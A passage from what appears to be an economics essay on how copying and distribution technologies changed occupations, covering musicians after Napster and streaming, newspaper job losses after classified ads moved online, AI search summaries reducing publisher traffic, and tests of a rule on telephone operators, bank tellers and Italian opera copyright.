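The Bureau expects the number of photographers to fall by 1 per cent by 2035. It expects smartphones and AI-generated stock images to reduce demand, but also expects more amateurs to start their own businesses.

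### Music revenue after Napster

Napster, a program that let people copy music from each other's computers, appeared in 1999. Estimates of how much revenue record companies then lost vary widely. *Revenue, New Products, and the Evolution of Music Quality since Napster* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) puts the fall at about 70 per cent in North America and Europe by 2012. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* (Waldfogel, 2015) puts it at about a third over a dozen years.

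Inflation may explain part of the gap. According to the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the record companies, American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2012. That is a fall of 52 per cent before adjusting for inflation and about 65 per cent after. The higher estimate therefore seems closer to the real loss, at least for the United States.

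Most economists who have studied the question think file sharing caused much of the decline in recorded music sales. Customers who had once bought a whole CD for one song could also now buy just that song as a download.

Record companies warned that lower revenue would leave less money for new music. But the cost of making and selling records fell sharply around the time file sharing arrived. A company typically spent about $1 million on a new pop act: $200,000 on an advance, $200,000 on recording, $300,000 on marketing and $300,000 on videos and touring. A musician could now record with software that cost a few hundred dollars and promote the music online. The number of new albums released each year rose by 50 per cent in the decade after 2000, even though the major companies released fewer.

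### Three measures of quality

More albums would be little use to listeners if the additional ones were bad, so *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (Waldfogel, 2012) estimated the quality of each year's new music in three ways.

Waldfogel's first measure of music quality used critics' lists, such as the best albums of a decade. He combined 88 rankings covering more than 16,000 works released between 1960 and 2007. Quality by this measure was falling in the late 1990s but was stable after 2000.

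The other two measures used radio play and sales. People play and buy a song less as it ages, so Waldfogel adjusted for age when comparing music from different years. If songs from 2003 had more listeners at five years old than songs from 1998 had at the same age, the 2003 songs would count as better. Both measures rose substantially after 1999.

All three measures also show that quality rose during the 1960s and was lower in the 1980s, which matches what many critics think about the history of pop. But each has weaknesses. A list of the hundred best albums of a decade contains a hundred albums however good the decade was, so only lists that cover longer periods can be used to compare decades. The other two measures assume that songs lose their audience at a steady rate. If radio stations began to favour recent music for reasons other than quality, recent music would seem better than it was.

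Waldfogel's results are good evidence that new music did not get noticeably worse. The NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012) acknowledges that they cannot show how good new music would have been if costs had fallen without file sharing.

### Why more attempts produced more good albums

Waldfogel's explanation is that nobody can reliably predict which music will succeed. Perhaps one album in ten made a profit even when record companies chose carefully. In the model, a company sees only how promising an album looks:

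promise = true quality + error

A record label releases an album if the album's promise is above a threshold, which depends on costs and expected revenue. File sharing raised the threshold by reducing revenue, while cheap recording and promotion lowered it. Since the number of releases grew, the drop in costs probably had the stronger effect.

Suppose 300 bands each want to release an album, and 21 of the albums would turn out to be good. When recording is expensive, companies release only the 100 that look most promising. If they could judge perfectly, those 100 would include all 21 good albums, and listeners would lose little by never hearing the rest.

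Now suppose companies often guess wrong. The 100 most promising albums include 10 good ones, the next 100 include 7 and the last 100 include 4. If costs fall and all 300 come out, listeners get 21 good albums instead of 10. The average album is slightly worse, because 7 per cent are good instead of 10 per cent, but listeners can ignore the bad ones.

The same change can be very hard on musicians. If spending falls from $30 million to $20 million at the same time, average revenue per album drops from $300,000 to about $67,000. Lower production costs offset some of the loss.

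The charts fit this explanation. Independent companies, which spend much less on each album, had 13 per cent of the artists on the Billboard 200, the weekly American album chart, in 2001 and 35 per cent in 2010. Many of these artists would probably have struggled to get a major-label contract. Arcade Fire's *The Suburbs*, for example, was an independent release that got little or no play on traditional radio, but it sold half a million copies and won the Grammy for best album.

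Success also became less concentrated. About 500 artists appeared on the Billboard 200 during 2000, and more than 1,000 did so during 2010. Since the chart always has 200 places, artists stayed on it for about half as long on average. Waldfogel estimates that the hundredth best-selling album sold about 3 per cent as many copies as the top one in the 1990s, and about 6 per cent as many in the following decade.

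This is the opposite of what the superstar model would predict from cheaper distribution. Recording had already let stars reach everyone, so the web mainly helped artists who previously couldn't reach a national audience.

### How streaming services divide the money

Streaming later restored much of the lost revenue. American recorded-music revenue stayed near $7 billion until 2015 and then rose to $17.7 billion in 2024, when streaming supplied 84 per cent of it. Adjusted for inflation, revenue in 2024 was still about a third lower than in 1999.

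Most streaming services put subscribers' money into a pool and divide it according to each artist's share of all plays. Suppose a service has two subscribers and passes on $7 from each. One plays a local band 10 times, and the other plays a star 90 times. The band gets a tenth of the $14, or $1.40, and the star gets $12.60. If each subscriber's money went only to the artists that person played, the band and the star would each get $7. Under pooling, every added track that people play, including any made with AI, reduces what all the others earn per play.

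In a 2022 study of music streaming, the CMA found that the number of artists with listeners in Britain had doubled from about 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, but the top 0.4 per cent received more than 60 per cent of the plays. An artist needed about 12 million British plays to earn £12,000 in 2021, and fewer than 1 per cent had that many. An artist with listeners in other countries would earn more, but very few could live on streaming alone.

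### Concerts and musicians' incomes

A concert is much harder to copy than a song, so musicians came to rely more on touring. The economist Alan Krueger found in *The Economics of Real Superstars* that the average price of an American concert ticket rose by 82 per cent between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17 per cent. He argued that bands had once kept ticket prices low because concertgoers often bought the album afterwards, and that they had less reason to do so once fans could copy the album for free.

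Krueger found that the share of concert revenue going to the top 1 per cent of performers rose from 26 per cent in 1982 to 56 per cent in 2003. File sharing can't explain most of this rise, because Napster didn't appear until 1999.

There is better evidence that file sharing helped smaller artists sell tickets. The economists Julie Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen compared album sales and concerts before and after Napster. They found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased concert revenue for smaller artists, perhaps because more people had heard their music. It barely affected stars' concert revenue. Free recordings seem to have complemented smaller artists' live performances, as silent films had complemented the work of cinema musicians.

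Most musicians now earn little from recordings. In a 2011 survey of more than 5,000 American musicians, the law professor Peter DiCola found that recordings provided about 6 per cent of their income on average and live performance 28 per cent. In another survey, by the Music Industry Research Association and Princeton University, the median musician earned $21,300 from music in 2017, and 61 per cent said their music income did not cover their living expenses.

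Neither survey followed musicians from before Napster, so we can't tell how much the typical musician lost. Musicians who had never had a recording contract had little recording income to lose, and some of them could now sell their music for the first time. The musicians who most clearly lost income were probably those who had lived on album sales but were not famous enough to fill large venues. James Mercer of the Shins said of the new conditions that "for a band at our level, it's all a bowl of cherries", but two of the band's albums had each sold more than half a million copies in the United States.

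## How the web removed the revenue that paid for newspaper reporting

Bands could still sell concert tickets when album sales fell. Newspapers had less to fall back on, because most of their income had never come from selling news. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) reports that American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers in 2000. Classified ads, the short notices for jobs, homes and used cars, brought in about 40 per cent of the advertising revenue. That was about a third of all revenue and nearly twice what readers paid.

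Newspaper ads cross-subsidized reporting, meaning that revenue from one product paid for another. Someone selling a car needed to reach people nearby, and the local newspaper reached most of them. The seller might not have cared whether the paper sent a reporter to council meetings, but the money from the ad helped pay the reporter.

### Cheaper delivery and lower revenue

The web made it almost free to deliver an article, which might seem like good news for companies that had been running printing presses and delivery trucks. But it also gave advertisers other ways to reach the same people. Suppose a newspaper that earns $10 million a year in print moves online. Its classified ads go to free websites, most of its display advertisers (the shops and banks that buy larger ads) go to search engines and social networks, and half of its readers' payments disappear:

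| | In print | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Classified ads | $3 million | $0 |
| Display ads | $5 million | $1 million |
| Readers | $2 million | $1 million |
| Printing and delivery | −$5 million | $0 |
| Ad sales and administration | −$2 million | −$1 million |
| Left for the newsroom and profit | $3 million | $1 million |

If the newsroom cost $2 million, the paper now has to cut that spending by at least half. Reporting still takes as much work, and no machine has replaced any reporters. The scribes and cinema musicians lost work because customers could get a cheap copy of what they made, but these reporters would lose their jobs even if everyone still read their articles.

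By 2010, American newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen by 47 per cent, to $26 billion, before adjusting for inflation. But the web changed many things at once, and a severe recession began in late 2007, so the national total can't show how much of the damage came from losing classified ads.

### Craigslist and the price of a classified ad

Researchers can separate some of these causes by studying Craigslist, a website for local classified ads. It started in San Francisco in 1995 and began expanding to other cities in 2000. It covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Most ads were free, and the site carried no display ads or news, so when it entered a city, it took classified customers from the local paper without giving readers another source of news.

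In *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2013), the economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu used Craigslist's gradual expansion to compare newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads with those that relied on them less, before and after the site arrived. Classified rates at the more reliant newspapers fell by 20.7 per cent, according to a summary by NYU Stern, Seamans's business school. Their subscription prices rose by 3.3 per cent, while circulation fell by 4.4 per cent and display-ad rates by 3.1 per cent.

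The damage could spread in this way because a newspaper sells to both readers and advertisers. If each extra subscriber brings in $200 of advertising, the paper has good reason to keep subscriptions cheap. If that falls to $100, the reason is weaker and the paper may raise its price. Some readers then cancel, and display advertisers pay less to reach the smaller audience.

Seamans and Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers lost roughly that amount to Craigslist, or about $600 million a year, which was only 3 per cent of their classified revenue in 2000. Craigslist is therefore better evidence of how newspapers respond to losing advertising than of why they lost so much of it. Specialised sites for jobs, cars and homes also took classified customers, and Google and Facebook took display advertising.

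### Which jobs and stories newspapers cut

Djourelova and colleagues followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010, using staff lists in a trade yearbook. They used difference-in-differences to compare papers in counties with a local Craigslist to papers in counties without one, or without one yet. Craigslist tended to open first in large places with good internet access, so they adjusted for both. After that adjustment, its arrival was not clearly related to the local paper's size or circulation.

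To identify papers that depended on classified ads, they checked which ones had a manager for those ads in 2000. At these papers, the arrival of Craigslist led to the following changes, compared with other papers:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| All jobs in the yearbook | Down 14 per cent |
| Advertising managers | Down 23 per cent |
| News executives and editors | Down 9 per cent |
| Politics editors | Down 24 per cent |
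| Sports and entertainment editors | No clear change |
| Copies sold per resident | Down 4 per cent |

The papers that relied less on classified ads showed no clear job cuts. All of these newspapers faced the spread of the internet, so the difference is good evidence that losing advertising led to job cuts, apart from the web's other effects.

Craigslist had no measurable effect on the number of newspapers in a county. The surviving papers also printed as many pages as before, but with fewer people. A forecaster who counted newspapers or pages in 2010 would have missed most of the change.

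The yearbook lists only about 21 jobs at the average paper, mostly managers and editors, so the study provides more evidence about the people who ran newspapers than about ordinary reporters or the staff who took classified ads over the phone.

Political coverage suffered most. In the 2021 working paper, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by around 30 per cent at newspapers that relied on classified ads. In the final version, the average fall is 12 per cent, according to Butts's *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (2025). The working paper found no fall in mentions of national party leaders, perhaps because a newspaper can buy articles about the president from a news agency but has to send its own reporter to cover a local race.

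Local politics was expensive to cover and did not attract many readers by itself, which may have made it seem sensible to cut. Surveys showed that the fall in newspaper reading came from people likely to be interested in the news pages, with no sign that people interested in classified ads were more likely to leave. The readers who left did not read more news online instead. The loss of advertising had made newspapers worse, so they lost readers as well.

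### How quickly rivals copy a story

Newspapers that hoped to replace advertising revenue with money from online readers also faced rivals who could copy their reporting within minutes. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019) studied French news websites with software they wrote to group articles about the same event, order them by publication time and find identical passages. A quarter of the stories were reproduced by another outlet in under four minutes, and only about a third of the online news text was original.

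Readers still favoured the outlets that did the reporting. The first version of the study, *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), estimated readership from each site's daily audience and how often people shared each article on Facebook. Original material was 32.6 per cent of what outlets published but 57.8 per cent of what people read, so it was read about 2.8 times as much as the same amount of copied text.

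The 2017 version concludes that reputation solves about 40 per cent of the copying problem. Original material would get 32.6 per cent of the reading if readers did not care who had done the reporting, and 100 per cent if copying earned nothing. Its actual share is 37 per cent of the way from the first figure to the second, which is roughly where the 40 per cent estimate comes from.

However, this measures attention, not profit. If an hour of reading earns the same whether the text is original or copied, original reporting pays better only if it costs less than 2.8 times as much to produce. Rewriting someone else's article can take a few minutes, while finding the story may have taken days. The published version makes only the weaker claim that readers' preference for original producers reduces the problem.

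### Newspaper jobs since 2005

American newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,500 in 2024, according to *America's news deserts grow as more local newspapers close* (Dudley, 2025). Monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are slightly lower, and fell from 85,700 jobs in December 2024 to a preliminary 78,800 a year later, according to *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. If the two series are comparable, newspapers lost 78 per cent of their jobs between 2005 and December 2025, and another year like 2025 would take the loss past 80 per cent.

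These totals include printers, drivers and advertising staff as well as journalists. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) counts only local journalists, and reports a fall from about 40 per 100,000 residents in 2002 to 7.8. That rate fell by about 81 per cent, but the number of journalists fell by about 77 per cent, because the population grew by nearly a fifth. The fall in the rate therefore overstates the case for counting local reporters as eliminated. The recent figure is in "journalist equivalents", so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

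Applying the same labels as in the earlier cases gives these results:

| Occupation | Headcount | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local reporters | Shrunk, close to eliminated | About 77 per cent fewer local journalists since 2002 |
| Newspaper editors | Probably shrunk | Losses at papers that relied on classified ads; total newspaper jobs down 78 per cent |
| Classified sales staff | Probably eliminated | Total newspaper jobs down 78 per cent, and most of what they sold went online |
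| Online news writers | Expanded | Almost none before the web |

The label for classified sales staff is an inference. Their jobs had to fall only slightly faster than newspaper jobs in general to pass the 80 per cent line, and newspapers had lost most of the classified advertising these staff sold. Editors are harder to judge because even a small paper with few reporters needs at least one editor.

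Online writing counts as an occupation that expanded because it was new, as printing was after Gutenberg. That doesn't mean the new jobs made up for those lost at newspapers, or went to the people who had lost them.

### Closed papers and smaller ones

The best-known measure of the decline is the number of papers that have closed. The United States had nearly 9,000 newspapers in 2004 and has about 5,400 now, a fall of 40 per cent, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), a report on research from Northwestern University's Medill School of journalism. Jobs fell much further because the average paper also shrank, from about 40 employees to about 15. Fortune (2025) reports that daily circulation fell from between 50 and 60 million to just over 15 million.

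The *Southern Illinoisan*, for example, is still open, but it has three news reporters to cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, and it prints three days a week.

The Medill researchers counted 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026. Fischer (2026), in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, compares this with 148 in the previous report and calculates that the pace rose by about 15 per cent. But the newer count may cover as many as fourteen months. If it does, and the earlier count covers twelve, papers closed at about 12 a month in both periods.

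The number of counties with no local news source rose more clearly, from 212 to 238. This was the largest increase in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026).

Some of the decline has causes other than the web. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18 per cent in the past year, partly because American mills closed or stopped making it, and by April only one American producer was left. Fewer than a tenth of the closures came from the ten largest newspaper companies, while about a third came from small independent owners, some of whom retired and could not find a buyer. Still, a paper with healthy advertising revenue could have survived the rise in newsprint prices. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about another 5 per cent in 2026.

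New outlets have replaced only some of those that closed. About 300 have opened in the past five years, including 75 in the last year, and most are online. They are mostly in cities, while the closures have hit rural areas hardest.

### Why national papers did better

A few national titles, such as the *New York Times*, have millions of subscribers, and some well-known journalists earn a living by selling newsletters directly to readers. Most local papers have shrunk. Sales of news have therefore become more unequal, although journalists' pay may not have changed to the same degree.

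The web lets a national paper sell the same article in every town, just as recording let singers sell the same performance in every town. This doesn't help local reporting, because few people outside a county want to read about its council. If a reporter costs $80,000 a year and a subscription brings in $100 a year, a local paper needs 800 subscribers to pay for that reporter. In a county with 4,000 adults, that is one in five, and fewer than one in five Americans pay for any news. A national paper can draw its 800 subscribers from the whole country.

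The superstar model explains why the national papers grew, but not all of the decline in local ones. Residents can't learn about a local school closure from the *New York Times*. Djourelova and colleagues also found that people who stopped reading local papers did not switch to national ones. Local papers seem to have lost more from the end of the cross-subsidy than from competition with better journalists elsewhere.

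A national audience does not fully protect a newspaper from job cuts. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* describes heavy layoffs at the *Washington Post*, despite its size and famous name.

### Norway and France

If lost advertising was the main problem, newspapers with other funding should have suffered less from the web. Norway is a useful test because its government has long subsidised newspapers. Djourelova and colleagues cite research by Manudeep Bhuller and others, who found that Norwegian newspapers' circulation fell a lot as broadband spread and that their editorial priorities changed. Public funding did not keep people reading print, so the technology had an effect of its own. But the subsidies may have limited the job losses that followed, and we can't tell from circulation figures alone whether they did.

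French newspapers lost advertising in the 1960s and 1970s, when television began to carry it, even though the way they distributed news had not changed. Charles Angelucci and Julia Cagé found that the newspapers then published less of the content that takes the most journalistic work. Together with the American evidence, this suggests that newspapers cut reporting when they lose advertising, whatever technology is responsible.

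### AI summaries and publishers' traffic

Many newspapers came to depend on Google for readers. Since 2024, Google has put AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above many of its search results. Someone who finds the answer in the summary may never visit the site that reported it.

Google Search sent 40 per cent fewer visitors to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than in July 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. If the previous year's fall was 20 per cent, publishers lost just over half of these visitors in two years. Ziff Davis, a large publisher, reported a similar fall of about 37 per cent, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026).

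Some publishers describe much larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's CMA that the share of searchers who clicked through to its sites fell by as much as 89 per cent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The phrase "as much as" suggests that this is the worst case, not the average. VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, writes that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios, which he helped found. The Chartbeat data suggest that most publishers have not reached that point.

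It is also unclear how much of the loss AI Overviews caused. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington study put their effect on search traffic to Wikipedia at only about 5 per cent. Google disputes even that figure because it objects to using referrals as a measure. *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company also tried to reassure publishers in June 2026.

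The two estimates can both be right. The Wikipedia study looked for the effect of the summaries alone, while Chartbeat's 40 per cent also includes people who now ask a chatbot instead of searching or who have lost interest in the news. News sites may also differ from an encyclopedia, whose readers often want more detail than a summary provides.

Total traffic is an even weaker guide. American visits to top news sites fell by 30 per cent between November 2024 and August 2026, based on a chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). But the starting month included a presidential election, when people read more news than usual, and traffic to the largest newspapers' websites had been falling for several years before AI Overviews appeared.

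How much a publisher loses depends on the share of its visits that come from Google. If search supplies 30 per cent of visits, a 40 per cent fall in search traffic removes 12 per cent of the total. A publisher with loyal subscribers may lose little revenue from this, but one that relies on advertising loses money with every missing visit.

Publishers have sued over the summaries, but Abu-Fadel reports that their cases have stalled. Google now offers ways to opt out and is testing licences and payments. The musicians' union won its royalty funds because record companies needed its members for new recordings, and AI summaries also need new reporting. But if other sites have already copied a story, a newspaper that withholds its article has less bargaining power than the musicians had, because Google can summarise the copies.

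## Which features predict elimination, tiering or expansion

Scribes lost work to a machine that copied books, but local reporters lost work without any machine writing their articles. Explaining both outcomes therefore requires more than knowing whether a technology can do the job. The five cases suggest eight features that might matter. Each needs a definition precise enough that two people would usually code an occupation the same way.

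| Feature | Code it "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Labour | Each sale needs less than half as much of the occupation's labour as before |
| Demand | Many people wanted the product but could not afford or reach it |
| Move | The technology created other work that most people in the occupation could already do |
| Reach | The technology newly let one seller serve customers in many towns |
| Entry | Newcomers could start selling without an employer or years of training |
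| Subsidy | Most of the money came from customers who were buying something else |
| Rights | Law or a contract let members of the occupation charge for copies |
| Human | At least a fifth of buyers kept paying for the handmade or live version |

The table below leaves out printers, portrait photographers and online news writers because the new technology created these occupations, and including them would make any rule about expansion look better than it is. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive, and a dash means the question doesn't apply.

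| Occupation | Labour | Demand | Move | Reach | Entry | Subsidy | Rights | Human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyists of books | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | No | No | Probably eliminated |
| Scholars | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | – | Headcount unknown; pay rose, not tiered |
| Miniature painters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Probably eliminated |
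| Musicians, 1920s radio | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Expanded |
| Cinema musicians | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Shrunk |
| Film actors, sound | No | No | – | No | No | No | No | – | Expanded |
| Entertainers, television | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Shrunk and tiered |
| Stock photographers | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | More sellers, lower average earnings |
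| Recording musicians, after Napster | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | More albums, less concentrated sales |
| Local reporters | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | – | Shrunk |
| Classified sales staff | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Probably eliminated |

Several of these answers are judgement calls. For example, the table counts cinema music as part of what audiences bought, but their tickets were for a film, so the film arguably subsidised the music.

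### Simple rules and the occupations that break them

Eight of the eleven occupations have enough evidence to show whether the number of jobs rose or fell. Six of these lost jobs, while film actors and musicians in the 1920s gained them.

The most obvious rule is that an occupation loses jobs if the labour needed per sale falls by more than half. This rule is right for six of the eight occupations, but predicting job losses every time would have been right just as often. The rule fails for musicians in the 1920s, whose numbers grew even though radio let one band reach far more listeners, and for local reporters, who lost jobs even though each article took as much work as before.

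Adding the cross-subsidy to the rule raises the number of cases it fits to seven. Under the revised rule, an occupation loses jobs if the technology saves most of its labour or if most of its money comes from customers who are buying something else. The musicians of the 1920s are the only remaining exception. However, reporters are the only occupation in the table with a cross-subsidy, so the addition fits their case but hasn't been tested on another.

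Unmet demand predicts that people will buy more of a product, but not that the trade producing it will expand. Copyists and miniature painters both worked in markets with a lot of unmet demand. Both trades collapsed because the extra sales needed too little of their labour, and the new work went to printers and photographers.

Workers' ability to move to other work also does little to preserve their occupation. Some miniature painters could earn a living by colouring photographs, but this meant giving up miniature painting as their occupation.

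Tiering should follow when a technology newly lets one seller serve many towns. This prediction holds for entertainers after television. It also holds for stock photographers and recording musicians after Napster, since agencies and record companies could already sell everywhere and the web did not create new stars. It fails for scholars, because print spread the best scholars' work across Europe, yet the pay gap between the highest-paid professors and the median professor narrowed. A famous professor's book did not replace other professors, because universities still needed someone to teach in each town.

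When anyone can enter a market, the number of sellers should rise and the average seller's earnings should fall. Both happened in stock photography, and revenue per album fell as the number of albums grew. Local news is an exception, because the number of local journalists fell even though anyone could publish news online.

Among occupations that lost most of their labour per sale, job losses also depended closely on whether buyers accepted the cheap version. The four occupations whose buyers accepted it seem to have lost at least half their jobs. In the two whose audiences kept paying for live shows, the number of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent and the number of musicians grew. This rule is partly circular, because much of the evidence that audiences kept paying for live music is that musicians kept their jobs. A forecaster in 1920 would not have had that evidence.

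### How easily a rule can fit by luck

With eight features and only eight cases, a feature can seem to predict the outcomes by chance. If someone filled in the table of features by tossing a coin, any one feature would have a 7 per cent chance of matching at least seven of the eight outcomes, either directly or in reverse. There would be about a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the eight features did so.

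Combining features makes this worse. If a rule can join any two features with "and" or "or", and can reverse either of them, there are 224 possible rules. With coin-toss data, about eleven of these should match at least seven of the eight outcomes. The rule about labour and cross-subsidies also matches seven, so its score is no evidence that it is true. It is worth taking seriously because each half has a plausible mechanism, and causal studies support some of the cases.

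A better test is to try the rule on occupations that played no part in making it.

### Telephone operators

Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers place local calls themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, expected the new equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 per cent. The rule therefore predicts that operators would lose jobs.

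AT&T converted similar cities to dial telephone service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences in timing to compare about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940. After a city converted, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

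According to Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, the national headcount, by contrast, rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century, because people made more calls and AT&T took decades to convert the whole network. A forecaster who checked the rule in 1950 would have concluded that it was wrong. But by 1984 the headcount had fallen to 40,000. If these counts cover the same kinds of employer, it fell 88 per cent in under forty years, so the occupation counts as eliminated.

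In 1964, when telephone operator jobs were already in decline, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearly over. She thought no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the whole range of credit card calls, directory inquiries and conference calls. AT&T's Bell System installed its first permanent electronic exchange the next year.

Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using genealogists' online family trees to trace women who changed their names at marriage. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later if their city had converted. Operators of all ages who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less if their city had converted. The article's text describes a 5 per cent fall for one group and an 8 per cent rise for the other, but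 its estimates show a total gap of about 5 per cent.

Younger women who had not yet started work did better. More of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses, so their employment rate did not fall, and there was no sign that they earned much less. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

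### Bank tellers, typesetters and wood engravers

The number of bank tellers in the United States grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, even though a cash machine could do in 30 seconds what took a teller several minutes. This is the best-known counterexample to the idea that machines reduce jobs. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, explains that branches became cheaper to run because each needed fewer tellers, so banks opened many more of them.

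The figures support this explanation less well than people usually assume. The number of tellers in an average branch fell from 21 to about 13, so banks would have needed 62 per cent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes an estimate that the number of urban branches rose by over 40 per cent between 1988 and 2004. Deregulation, which let banks open more branches, accounts for part of that rise. Bessen notes that bank employment surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s, before cash machines were widespread, so some of the growth in teller jobs had little to do with them.

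Then customers began to bank on their phones. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which includes part-time jobs, gives 339,200 for 2025 and projects a further 13 per cent decline by 2035. If that series is comparable with the Ford School's, teller jobs have fallen by about 43 per cent since 2010 and the occupation counts as shrunk. An economist at an investment firm writes in Fortune (2026) that 9 per cent of customers mainly used a branch in 2025, down from 36 per cent in 2007, though he adds that technology was not the only cause.

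Tellers and local reporters had a similar weakness. Both depended on customers coming for something else, a branch for tellers and advertisements for reporters. We could make the rule fit tellers by widening the cross-subsidy feature to include them, but changing a definition after seeing the result is how people end up with rules that fit past cases and fail on the next one.

Typesetters fit the rule as it stands. Before the 1980s, a graphic designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who set it and redid it whenever the designer marked corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers make the changes themselves. Bessen reports that the number of typesetters fell and the number of graphic designers rose. The rule also fits designers, because the software did not take over most of their work. Page layout on a computer went to designers, though typesetters might have seemed well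 placed to do it. Without headcounts, we can't tell whether typesetting was eliminated as an occupation or only shrank.

Wood engravers are a weaker test of the rule. They cut pictures into blocks of wood so that newspapers and magazines could print them alongside text. Late in the nineteenth century, the halftone process let printers reproduce photographs directly by breaking them into small dots. The rule predicts a fall in the number of engravers, and the usual history describes one, with a few admired engravers carrying on as artists. But that history doesn't include a count of engravers, and people are most likely to remember the few who carried on as artists.

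| Occupation | The rule predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Fall | Rose nationally until about 1950, then eliminated |
| Bank tellers, cash machines | Fall | Rose until about 2010 |
| Typesetters | Fall | Fell |
| Graphic designers | No fall | Rose |
| Wood engravers | Fall | Fell, by the usual account |

The rule is right about the final direction in four of the five cases, but always predicting a fall would have been right in three. The cases were also already famous, so anyone choosing them for a test roughly knows the answers in advance.

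### Copyright and Italian opera

Few of the occupations in the feature table had rights over copies, so those cases provide little evidence about whether such rights help. Italian opera is a much better test, because some states introduced copyright decades before others for reasons unrelated to music.

Without copyright, a theatre paid a composer once, for writing the opera. Other theatres could bribe a copyist for the score, or hire a minor composer to write new orchestral parts around the printed vocal score. In 1801, Lombardy and Venetia, which Napoleon had conquered, adopted a French law that gave composers rights for life and their heirs ten more years. States that came under French influence after 1804 got a new French legal code that did not include copyright, and none of them introduced copyright until the 1820s.

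In *Copyright and Creativity*, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) collected data on 2,598 operas from eight Italian states and used difference-in-differences to compare states with and without a copyright law. Lombardy and Venetia had averaged 1.4 new operas a year before 1801. The law added an estimated 2.2 a year, a rise of 157 per cent. Excluding Milan and Venice, the two main centres of opera, the rise was 66 per cent.

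The new operas also stayed popular for longer. More of them appeared in a standard list of notable performances, reached the Metropolitan Opera in New York, or were still for sale on Amazon two centuries later. Letters and contracts suggest this was because composers used the law to charge for repeat performances, so an opera that stayed popular earned them more. Rossini, who thought the theatres of Naples paid too little, reportedly announced that his pieces for them would have "nothing new in them but the variations".

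*Giorcelli and Moser (2015)*, Copyright Evidence's commentary on an early draft, calls it a fundamental flaw not to consider that Lombardy and Venetia might simply have been richer. The 2020 version answers much of this criticism by reporting that states with and without copyright had similar incomes per head, similar numbers of theatre seats and similar earlier trends in new operas. Composers did not move in from other Italian states either, though some who had worked abroad came home. Still, only two neighbouring states adopted the law in 1801, so anything else that happened to both around then could have affected the result. The other states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840 and then produced more operas too, which makes a coincidence less likely.

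Opera output did not rise when states extended copyright beyond the composer's life plus ten years, because few operas were still popular enough to earn anything by then. Giorcelli and Moser add in *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?* that long terms make it more expensive for later artists to build on existing work.

Giorcelli and Moser counted operas, not jobs, so we don't know how many more people could make a living from composing. The result also applies only to people whose own work others want to copy. Copyright would not have helped scribes, because the texts they copied were not theirs. It protects reporters only partly, since it usually covers the wording of an article but not the facts in it.

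### How often occupations disappear

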